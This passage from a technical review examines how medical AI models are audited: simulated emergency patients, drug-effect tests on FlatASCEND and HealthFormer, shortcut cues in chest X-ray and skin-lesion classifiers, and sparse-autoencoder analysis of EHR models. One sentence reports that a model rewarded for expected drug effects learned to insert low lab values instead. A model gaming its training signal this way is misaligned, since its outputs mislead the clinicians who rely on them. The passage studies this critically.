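The invented patients also differ from the training data as a group. The researchers measured the difference using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one dataset would have to move to match those in another. The distance from the MIMIC-III training data was 12.4 for the ordinary test patients and 33.4 for the invented patients with several abnormal vital signs. The researchers averaged the distances for individual variables, so the measure misses impossible combinations of values and probably understates how unusual these patients are.

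They accept that the models' poor performance was somewhat expected given this difference, but argue that a hospital can't choose its patients and that a model that fails on a possible real emergency is unsafe whatever the reason. This argument is convincing for cases such as severe hypothermia, which do occur. It doesn't apply to the impossible patients, and it doesn't justify labelling every critical case as a death.

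The 66% is therefore a poor estimate of how many emergencies a model would miss, though Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) presents it as the share of critical injuries that hospitals would miss by relying on today's models. The invented cases are based on eight real patients and do not reflect how often each emergency occurs. Bedside monitors in intensive care also sound an alarm when oxygen or heart rate reaches a dangerous level, whether or not a mortality model reacts.

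Whether predicted risk rises or falls is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on labelling anyone as a death. A lower predicted risk is hard to defend for a patient whose six vital signs have all become dangerously high. The channel-wise LSTM raised its prediction in over 90% of the cases with high values, the plain LSTM in about two-thirds, and logistic regression in none. An auditor could strengthen the test by starting from several hundred real patients and asking doctors to reject impossible cases before running the models.

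The record of a real emergency also shows how staff responded, such as by ordering extra blood tests, and an invented record may lack this information. A model that relies on it would do better with real patients than with invented ones. But it would be relying on clinicians having already recognized the emergency, as the first Epic sepsis model partly seemed to do.

Danfeng Yao, who designed the study, told Axios (*AI failed to detect critical health conditions*, 2025) that "purely data-driven training alone is not sufficient". Her team suggests building medical knowledge into models, or using simple rules to pick out obvious emergencies before running a model. The rules seem easier to check, though they would not correct the model's predictions for less extreme patients.

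### Testing whether a model knows what drugs do

Auditors can also change the treatment entered for a patient and check whether the predicted outcome moves in the right direction. They don't need to label invented patients as dead or alive for this, because randomised trials have already measured the effects of many drugs.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, ran such a test on their model, which can generate a continuation of a patient's record. They made two copies of each patient's record up to a treatment decision, then added a drug to one and an alternative treatment to the other. They generated at least 200 continuations of each copy, blocking other drugs of the same class during generation, and compared the average outcomes for each patient. Each comparison used 500 MIMIC-IV patients.

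The model represents each laboratory result as one of five bands, from the lowest 20% of values to the highest 20%. A simulated effect of +0.1 therefore means that the result rose by a tenth of a band on average.

| Drug and outcome | Simulated effect | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| warfarin, blood clotting time (INR) | +0.052 | correct |
| steroid, glucose | +0.119 | correct |
| furosemide compared with spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 | correct |
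| diuretic, potassium | −0.040 | correct |
| drug to raise blood pressure, deaths | +6.9 points | matches prescribing pattern |
| statin in sepsis, deaths | −0.4 points | matches prescribing pattern |
| insulin, glucose | +0.104 | wrong |
| any anticoagulant, blood clotting time (INR) | −0.011 | wrong |
| steroid in sepsis, deaths | +1.4 points | wrong |
| statin, glucose | +0.012 | wrong, no effect expected |

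Only the first four count as evidence that the model has learned how drugs work. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to patients in shock, who often die, so the model associates the drugs with death. The researchers scored this association as correct because it matches the records, but scored insulin as wrong for essentially the same error. A doctor who asked the model about either treatment would get dangerous advice. The last verdict may be too harsh, since trials have found that statins do raise blood sugar slightly.

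Four correct directions out of ten is also no better than guessing. Across MIMIC-IV and a second dataset, the model got 20 of 26 directions right, which would rarely happen by chance. But that total counts some drug pairs more than once, and many of the effects are close to zero.

The researchers treated each patient, not each simulated future, as one observation. In an earlier analysis of warfarin, they had pooled 200 simulations for each of 200 patients and obtained a p-value below 0.0001. Counting each patient once raised it to 0.717. Simulating more futures measures the model's predictions for those patients more precisely, but it doesn't increase the number of patients.

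Another experiment suggests that the correct and incorrect directions have different origins. When the researchers shuffled the order of events in patients' records, the simulated effects of steroids on glucose and diuretics on potassium fell by about half, while the effect of insulin hardly changed. This would make sense if the model links insulin with high glucose for everyone, while its predictions about the other two drugs depend on the patient's history. The experiment covered only these three comparisons.

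### Wrong about insulin, right about patients

Sainsbury and colleagues had obtained an AUROC of 0.914 for death in hospital from the same model's representations, using the first 48 hours of data. A model can predict this well even if it has learned the effect of insulin backwards, because prediction depends on what usually follows an insulin order, and doctors order insulin for people with high glucose.

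Suppose 100 patients all have glucose in the highest band, so the model receives identical records for them. Half have a level of 200 mg/dL and receive no insulin. The other half have a level of 350 mg/dL, and insulin lowers it by 100.

| Patients | Glucose before | Treatment | Glucose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | none | 200 |
| 50 | 350 | insulin | 250 |

A model that uses the insulin order can correctly predict 200 for everyone in the first group and 250 for everyone in the second. If it ignored the order, its best prediction would be 225 for all 100 patients, which is off by 25 each time. Training therefore leads the model to associate insulin with higher glucose. But if an auditor adds insulin to a record, the predicted glucose rises by 50, whereas the real drug would lower the patient's glucose by 100.

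Exact glucose values would solve the problem in this example. In a hospital, some of the distortion would probably remain, because doctors also act on things that never enter the record, such as how a patient looks.

A hospital that uses the model only to rank patients by risk can tolerate an error about insulin as long as its doctors keep prescribing in the same way. The error becomes serious if the hospital uses the model to choose treatments or moves it to a place where doctors prescribe differently.

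Training the model to pass the test is not a good solution. When Sainsbury and colleagues rewarded their model for simulating the expected drug effects on a separate diabetes dataset, three comparisons that had been correct became wrong. The model had learned to insert low laboratory values directly into the simulated records, without learning anything about the drugs.

### Simulated trials with HealthFormer

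A model called HealthFormer did much better at predicting the direction of drug effects. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained on data from more than 15,000 people in a long-term health study. Participants provided blood tests, body scans, continuous glucose readings, and sleep and diet data, whether or not they were ill.

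The researchers took 41 comparisons with published results, mostly from randomised trials. For each one, they created artificial participants with the same average characteristics as the real ones, added the drug or activity to each participant's data, and had the model predict the change. The model predicted the right direction in all 41 comparisons, and in 30 the predicted size fell within the published 95% confidence interval.

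| Treatment and outcome | Predicted change | Published change |
|---|---|---|
| amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | −7.9% | −7.5% |
| ramipril, systolic blood pressure | −10.1% | −2.4% |
| empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | −9.8% | −3.1% |
| rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | −24.7% | −46% |
| high-dose semaglutide, body weight | −8.3% | −14.9% |

The model underestimated the effects of the strongest treatments, partly because its data did not distinguish high statin doses from moderate ones. It overestimated several side benefits, such as the effect of the diabetes drug empagliflozin on blood pressure. Lutsker and colleagues suggest that the model's estimate of the drug's effect includes other improvements that tend to happen at the same time.

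All 41 outcomes improved with treatment, so a model that had learned only that people get healthier after starting any treatment would also get a perfect score on direction. Lutsker and colleagues argue that HealthFormer has learned more than this, and the close match in effect size for many treatments supports this claim. A harder test would include drugs that make an outcome worse or leave it unchanged, such as steroids and glucose in the FlatASCEND test.

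HealthFormer may also have had an easier task, because in a health study with visits about two years apart, a drug has time to work before the next measurement. In intensive care, doctors often give insulin while glucose is still rising, so the next few readings are high.

The researchers also tested the model on 200 people in a six-month nutrition trial that was not part of its training data. Predicted and actual changes had an average correlation of 0.64 across the six outcomes with the most data. These predictions used glucose readings, diet records and some clinical measurements taken during the trial, when part of the effect was already visible. When the model used only measurements from before the trial, the correlation was 0.39, which is closer to what a doctor choosing a diet for a new patient could expect.

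Lutsker and colleagues say that HealthFormer learns associations and does not establish how a treatment would affect an individual. They propose checking its predictions against new randomised trials before anyone uses the predictions to choose treatments.

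## X-ray and skin-lesion classifiers that relied on the wrong visual evidence

An auditor can test what a model has learned about insulin by adding an insulin order to a patient's record. Images are harder to audit because a single pixel has no medical meaning, so the auditor must first work out which visual cues the model responds to. The best-known early cases of models relying on the wrong cues involve chest X-rays.

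### A pneumonia model that identified the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on X-rays of new patients from the same hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana hospitals that had supplied no training data.

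| Trained on | AUROC, new patients from the same source | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Nearly all of the large apparent advantage of the model trained on both hospitals' X-rays came from comparing patients across the two hospitals. It scored only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, partly because Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

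A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would therefore do well. About 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of those without it came from the NIH. Counting ties as half, the rule's AUROC is

$$0.915\times0.799+\tfrac12\,(0.915\times0.201+0.085\times0.799)\approx0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test patients.

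They then trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it correctly classified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

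This shows that the images contain information about which hospital they came from, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To test whether it did, the researchers retrained the model on five groups of 20,000 patients, with half of each group from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
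|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on patients from those two hospitals. This is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that it got worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. In the original comparison, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, so combining the data did not make the model worse, but it greatly inflated the internal test score.

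Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only after looking through the images.

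Some misleading cues are the same in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could pass a test at another hospital and still miss emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet.

### COVID-19 models trained on mismatched collections

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design by combining 112,120 NIH images with 408 COVID-19 images gathered from scientific publications and websites.

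The models did very well on new images from the two collections they were trained on but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. For example, a model whose AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.75 has lost half of its advantage over chance. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset, even though both groups of Spanish patients came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only against cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

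The team rebuilt the models it audited because developers had mostly published instructions for building them instead of the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team created hundreds of variants to allow for differences in training. The results therefore apply to a common way of building these models, not to any particular product.

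To find the cues, the researchers trained a generative network to make X-rays from one group look like X-rays from the other. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The network would learn such differences between the collections whether or not the classifiers used them. But when the researchers gave the altered images to the classifiers, the predictions usually switched, so the classifiers must have used at least some of the changes.

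The team then tested individual cues by editing images by hand.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| replace a COVID-19 patient's marker with another patient's | −5.63 | divided by about 280 |
| give the other patient the COVID-19 patient's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million |
| move another patient's shoulders to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 |

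As a control, the researchers repeated each edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size, and at most four of the 1,000 had a larger effect than the real edit. These figures come from a few images, so they show that the models used the cues but not how often the cues decided a prediction.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of the performance disappeared in the new hospitals, and that some of the rest may come from shortcuts that work in both places, such as the difference in patient positioning, which appeared in both datasets. They also showed that networks can identify a patient's sex in both datasets, but did not test whether the COVID-19 classifiers used it. Their conclusion is plausible, but they inferred it and did not measure it directly.

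Auditors can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. This method can only find cues that someone has built a detector for.

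### What a heat map leaves out

DeGrave and colleagues began their search for cues with heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. Their method compares an image $x$ with many reference images $x'$ and gives pixel $i$ the score

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The first factor is how much the pixel differs from the same pixel in the reference image. The second is how strongly the model's output $f$ responds to a small change in that pixel, measured at random points between the reference image and the real one. A pixel scores highly if both factors are large.

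A heat map shows which regions of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those regions did. If it highlights the lungs, the model may have responded to fluid in them or to the way one hospital's scanner renders lung tissue. Some of the COVID-19 heat maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted markers, image corners or the diaphragm. A reviewer who saw only those highlighting the lungs would have approved a model that relied heavily on shortcuts.

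Heat maps are also poor at revealing cues that are spread across an image, such as brightness or the traces, present in most regions of the NIH's X-rays, that identified where they came from. They can still help auditors decide what to test. The COVID-19 maps correctly highlighted the markers and shoulders, but the edited images were needed to show that these affected the predictions.

### Altering skin lesions until the prediction changes

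Heat maps are especially uninformative for skin lesions because a mole's colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same pixels. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images, which are realistic copies of a photograph altered just enough to change a classifier's prediction.

Researchers audited five classifiers for distinguishing melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes such as moles. Two were academic models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. They built the fifth themselves to resemble the winner of a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on the only test set known to contain no images from their training data. The developers of several other prominent classifiers declined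 to share their models, so outsiders could not audit them in this way.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to make two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would rate as benign and one as malignant. They trained the model to keep each version close to the original and change only what moved the classifier's prediction in the intended direction. Comparing the two versions with each other reduces the risk of blaming the classifier for a flaw, such as slight blurring, that the generative model adds to every image.

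Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of pairs without knowing which version was which. They noted every difference and which image looked more like melanoma. The researchers linked an attribute to malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.

| Attribute | Classifiers affected | Medical basis |
|---|---|---|
| darker lesion | all five | sound, dermatologists use it |
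| irregular network of pigment in the lesion | DeepDerm and both apps, on magnified images | sound, dermatologists use it |
| texture of the surrounding skin | some | doubtful |
| colour balance of the photograph | some | none |
| hairiness of the skin | at least one | none |

The dermatologists noted a darker lesion more often than any other difference, and it usually raised the predicted risk of melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, but its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that a classifier had wrongly linked hairiness with melanoma.

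Skin texture is harder to judge than the other doubtful cues because it might indicate sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so the same mole could get a different result if photographed in another room. The audit appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

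The counts show how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, not how much it affected the prediction. A faint change in colour could have a large effect without anyone seeing it. Several attributes can also change in the same image. If the lesion gets darker and the skin gets hairier, an auditor would have to alter one at a time to find out which change mattered. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a similar method developed at Google and treats the cues it finds as hypotheses.

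### Race in the image

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which even specialists cannot do. Like the result for the network that identified the hospital, this shows that networks can encode such information, but not that they use it for diagnosis.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that models that encode demographic information more strongly tend to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Developers could correct these differences at the original hospital, but the corrections did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to stay fairer there.

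A correction that works at one hospital can fail at another. Suppose a model misses 30 of 100 sick patients in one group and 20 of 100 in another, because the first group's clinic has an older scanner. The developer lowers the alarm threshold for the first group until the model misses 20 in both. At a hospital where both groups are scanned on the newer machine, the model would have missed 20 in each group without the correction. The lower threshold gives the first group more false alarms there and creates a new difference between the groups.

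The link between how strongly models encode race and how unequal their errors are is only a correlation. A model may encode race strongly because its training data differed between groups in other ways, such as the scanners used, and those differences could cause the errors directly. To show that a model uses race, researchers would need an experiment like the one on hospitals, changing how strongly race predicts the disease in the training data and keeping everything else the same.

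Models can also encode demographic information without being trained to predict it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) separated two image models' internal representations of CT and MRI scans into individual features. Some features corresponded to demographics, others to organs or types of scan. The study did not test whether any diagnosis depended on these features.

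### Searching embeddings for shortcuts

Hospitals and developers increasingly reuse large image models, so a shortcut in one of them could spread to many diagnostic tools. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, offer free software that searches for shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers into which such models condense each image. It looks for cases where

$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0$$

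The criterion is met when the embedding $E$ still contains information about an attribute $A$, such as sex, after accounting for the diagnosis $Y$. Because it measures encoding, it also picks up harmless differences in anatomy. Cajas and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a model relies on the attribute.

The software includes more than 20 detectors, and the researchers compared 13 that need only the embeddings and patient labels. Some are probes, some look for clusters of similar patients, and others compare predictions between groups. On artificial data containing no shortcut, three of the detectors reported one every time. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged sex as a possible shortcut, depending on the image model, and 6 or 7 flagged race. Without the three unreliable detectors, the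 counts fall to 3 to 5 out of 10 for sex and 3 or 4 for race.

The probes detected sex in the embeddings of most of the image models but never detected race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that race is encoded in a pattern too complicated for a simple classifier to detect. This is plausible, since Gichoya and colleagues had shown that networks can identify race from X-rays. An auditor who used only probes would wrongly conclude that the embeddings contain no information about race.

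However, the other detectors provide weak evidence for this explanation. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from Boston, five detectors flagged race in an image model called RAD-DINO. Three of those always raise an alarm. A fourth raised an alarm every time on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers that contained no shortcut, and RAD-DINO's embeddings are longer, at 768 numbers. That leaves only the fifth, which looks for clusters. In every image model, the detectors that flagged race were the same ones that flagged age, which the researchers attribute to thresholds too crude to distinguish the two.

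Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but can miss obvious cases. In the artificial data, requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree produced no false alarms but missed the weakest shortcuts. Only six of the 13 detectors flagged sex in RAD-DINO's embeddings of the Boston X-rays, so a similar rule would have missed it, even though a probe could identify sex from the embeddings almost perfectly.

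Results on artificial data may also be a poor guide to real images. One detector falsely reported shortcuts in all shortcut-free artificial embeddings with 256 or more dimensions, yet it flagged nothing in the X-rays, not even patient sex. Detectors can therefore disagree because of how the information is encoded or because their thresholds are badly set.

An auditor can check whether the detectors are responding to sex or race by randomly shuffling those labels among the patients and running the detectors again. Any detector that still gives a positive result is responding to something else. If a probe detects sex with the original labels, the auditor can remove the direction it found from the embeddings and see whether the predicted diagnoses change. This would test whether the model uses that information, although other traces of sex might remain. For race there may be no single direction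 to remove, so the auditor would need altered images or a new model trained on data in which disease is equally common in every group.

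## Opening an EHR foundation model with sparse autoencoders

The tests for sex and race in image embeddings start from an attribute the auditor has chosen. A model trained on hospital records could also rely on patterns nobody has thought to test for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. In principle, this produces a list of what the model has learned, including things nobody was looking for.

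Reading the activations directly doesn't work because each number usually responds to several unrelated concepts. *Glyph* (2026) gives this as its reason for applying SAEs to models of medical images, reports and laboratory results. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent far more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. An SAE can separate the patterns because only a few concepts are relevant at any one moment.

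### Rebuilding the hidden state from a few features

Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs on FlatASCEND, the 14.5-million-parameter model from the drug tests. The list of 384 numbers that FlatASCEND computes for an event at a given layer is the hidden state $\mathbf h$. The SAE rewrites this list using a dictionary of 3,072 features:

$$\mathbf z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf h+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}},\,K),\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$$

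The first formula is the encoder. It computes a score for every feature, keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Sainsbury and colleagues mostly used $K=16$. The second formula is the decoder. Each feature has a direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder multiplies the 16 directions by their scores and adds them up. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise the squared difference between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one, while FlatASCEND itself stays fixed:

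$$\mathcal L=\lVert\mathbf h-\hat{\mathbf h}\rVert^2$$

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first rises with troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the second rises with the white-cell count. One patient's state is (3, 4), and the SAE can keep only one of three features.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Rebuilt state | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 16 |
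| B | (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 4) | 9 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

The encoder keeps C, which rebuilds the state exactly. If many patients have both findings in these proportions, training will tend to produce a feature for the combination. The loss depends only on how well the SAE rebuilds the hidden state, not on whether a feature makes medical sense or affects the model's predictions.

Researchers usually report an SAE's explained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that it reproduces. At layer 6 of FlatASCEND, it was 0.895 on MIMIC-IV and 0.848 on INSPECT, a Stanford dataset of about 19,000 outpatients. Keeping 32 features per event instead of 16 raised the INSPECT figure to 0.939, whereas doubling the size of the dictionary raised it by only 0.003. A more complete description therefore requires more active features per event, which makes it harder to read.

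### From single events to combinations

FlatASCEND gives each kind of event, such as "troponin in the highest of five bands", its own token. Sainsbury and colleagues counted how many kinds of token activated each feature on INSPECT.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| average kinds of token per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| features that respond to one kind of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| features confined to one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |

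At layer 0 the model has not yet combined an event with earlier ones, so the features mostly detect single tokens. Later layers add information from the rest of the record. Sainsbury and colleagues interpret this change as a progression from tokens to clinical concepts. This is plausible, because a feature for "this patient is on a ventilator" could be active on almost any event during ventilation.

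However, a feature with no clear meaning would also respond to many tokens, and 30 tokens is about one in seven of the 220 in the INSPECT vocabulary. At layer 6, 92.2% of features drew more than half of their activation from one category, but the categories are as broad as "laboratory tests". Repeating the counts on a copy of FlatASCEND with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from medical knowledge.

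Explained variance is lowest at layer 6 on INSPECT, but on MIMIC-IV it keeps falling after layer 6 and reaches 0.884 at layer 9. The researchers nevertheless report that layer 6 is the hardest to reconstruct in both datasets, and they take this as a sign that its representations are the most distributed.

### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature by hand, a researcher lists the events that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. For feature 2187, from layer 6 on MIMIC-IV, troponin results in the highest band accounted for 30% of activations. The feature also responded to white-cell counts in the highest band (leukocytosis) and to electrolyte replacement. Sainsbury and colleagues named it "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis". When they tested each feature on its own, this one was the strongest predictor of death.

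The name is reasonable but leaves out electrolyte replacement, which is a treatment. It also doesn't identify a disease, because a heart attack and severe sepsis can each raise both troponin and the white-cell count. Doctors order troponin tests mainly when they suspect a heart problem, so the feature may partly reflect their suspicion. The link with death also appears to have been measured over complete stays, so signs of approaching death may have strengthened it.

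A list of what activates a feature does not show what the feature misses. Suppose feature 2187 activates 1,000 times, 300 of them at high troponin results, and the records contain 3,000 such results. The feature misses 90% of them, and removing it would leave most of the model's information about troponin in place. An auditor could check the feature's name by lowering only the troponin result in a patient's record, then only the white-cell count, and measuring how far the feature's activation falls each time.

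Other features clearly include treatment. Feature 696 responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. Feature 658 responds mainly to very high white-cell counts, but also to antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Together these look like sepsis that a doctor has already begun to treat. Given the experience with the first Epic sepsis model, an auditor would want to know whether FlatASCEND's predictions rely on this feature.

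An SAE can have thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model name them, but language models can find a plausible name for almost anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on general language models while keeping key parts of each SAE at random values or close to them. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Other researchers found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also receive plausible explanations. A plausible name is therefore weak evidence that a feature corresponds to something the model has learned.

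Standard TopK SAEs can also split one condition across many narrow features, a known fault called feature splitting. A dictionary might have one feature for kidney failure with high potassium and another for kidney failure with dialysis, instead of a single feature for kidney failure. An auditor who removed only one of them would underestimate how much kidney failure affects the model's predictions. To counter this, *Glyph* uses nested dictionaries, in which the smallest has to represent broad concepts and the larger ones add detail.

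### Syndromes and circuits in a MIMIC-IV model

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies SAEs to a foundation model trained on MIMIC-IV and uses a language model to interpret the features. The researchers report that the model has learned its own ontology, or system of medical categories, which differs from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) that coders use. Some single features appear to match known syndromes, groups of symptoms and findings that occur together. The abstract calls these "candidate matches" and gives no figures for any results, so it is hard to judge how close the matches are.

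Unsurprisingly, the ontology differs from the ICD. To predict the next event in a record, a model may need a category such as "sedated and on a ventilator", which is a state of care rather than a disease. But the ontology also depends on the SAE that produced the features and the language model that interpreted them, so another SAE trained on the same EHR model might produce different categories.

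One of the study's two checks compares the features with diagnosis codes that the researchers held out. If a feature were active in 80% of patients with a diabetes code and 10% of other patients, it would carry information about diabetes, but it might still respond only to insulin orders.

The other check uses activation patching to examine how features in different layers are connected. The study reports that syndrome features build on simpler features in earlier layers, through connections the researchers call circuits. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one patient, saves some of its activations, and inserts them while the model processes another patient. Suppose an early feature responds to high lactate and a later one to septic shock. The researcher copies the lactate feature's value from a patient in shock into the run for a stable patient. If the shock feature then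 rises from 0.2 to 0.9, it depends at least partly on the lactate feature.

The study found measurable effects of this kind between pairs of features. This is better evidence than a correlation, but almost any large change to an early layer will affect later ones. A stronger test would compare the effect of changing the chosen feature with that of changing random features, and check whether the effect reaches the model's output.

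### Removing the INR features from FlatASCEND

Sainsbury and colleagues made both comparisons for warfarin because FlatASCEND had correctly simulated the rise it causes in the INR, a measure of clotting time. They chose features that respond to high INR results, set those features to zero, and then simulated 200 futures with warfarin and 200 without it for each of 200 patients. If the model uses these features to link warfarin with the INR, removing them should weaken the simulated effect.

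The obvious way to remove a feature is to set its score to zero, rebuild the hidden state and put the result back into the model, but this also introduces an error of roughly 10% at every event because the SAE rebuilds hidden states imperfectly. That error can easily hide the effect of a single feature. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 10, and the SAE rebuilds it as 9, with the INR feature contributing 0.5. Removing the feature this way changes the number to 8.5, and two-thirds of that change comes from the rebuilding error rather than from removing the INR feature.

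The researchers therefore developed what they call delta mode, which adds only the difference between two reconstructions to the original hidden state:

$$\hat{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h+\big(W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf z\odot\mathbf m)+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}\big)-\big(W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}\big)$$

The mask $\mathbf m$ contains a 0 for each removed feature and a 1 for every other, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Most terms cancel, which leaves

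$$\hat{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{removed}} z_i\,\mathbf d_i$$

where $\mathbf d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. In the example, the number becomes 9.5. If the auditor removes nothing, the hidden state doesn't change at all. Delta mode reduced the noise from the intervention by a factor of about 86, from ±0.43 to ±0.005 on an odds-ratio scale.

The researchers compared the INR features with 10 to 20 random sets of the same size. A negative number means the simulated effect of warfarin weakened.

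| Experiment | INR features | Random sets, average | Random sets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| layer 6, delta mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| layer 9, delta mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| layer 9, delta mode, scaled | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

All four effects fell within the range for random features. Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive, noting that the INR features had a larger effect than the average for random features in three of the four experiments. But in one of those three, the experiment with full reconstruction, removing the INR features made the warfarin effect stronger, the opposite of what they expected.

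The scaled experiment produced the largest change, −0.140, but it is also the hardest to interpret. It multiplied each feature by a number that could be negative instead of setting it to zero, so it could do more than remove the feature. In the drug tests, the simulated effect of warfarin was only +0.052. If the effect was similar here, the change would have reversed it, which may mean the intervention damaged the model.

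The experiments were also too small to give a clear positive result. With 20 random sets, the chosen features would have the most extreme effect 1 time in 21 by chance, and with 10 sets, 1 time in 11. The researchers partly blame the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, but three of the four experiments used delta mode, which keeps that error out of the model. The remaining variation probably comes from chance differences between the simulated futures, or from randomly chosen features that also affect the result.

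As with any ablation, the model may also encode the same information in other features or in the part of the hidden state that the SAE doesn't capture.

### What the dictionary leaves out

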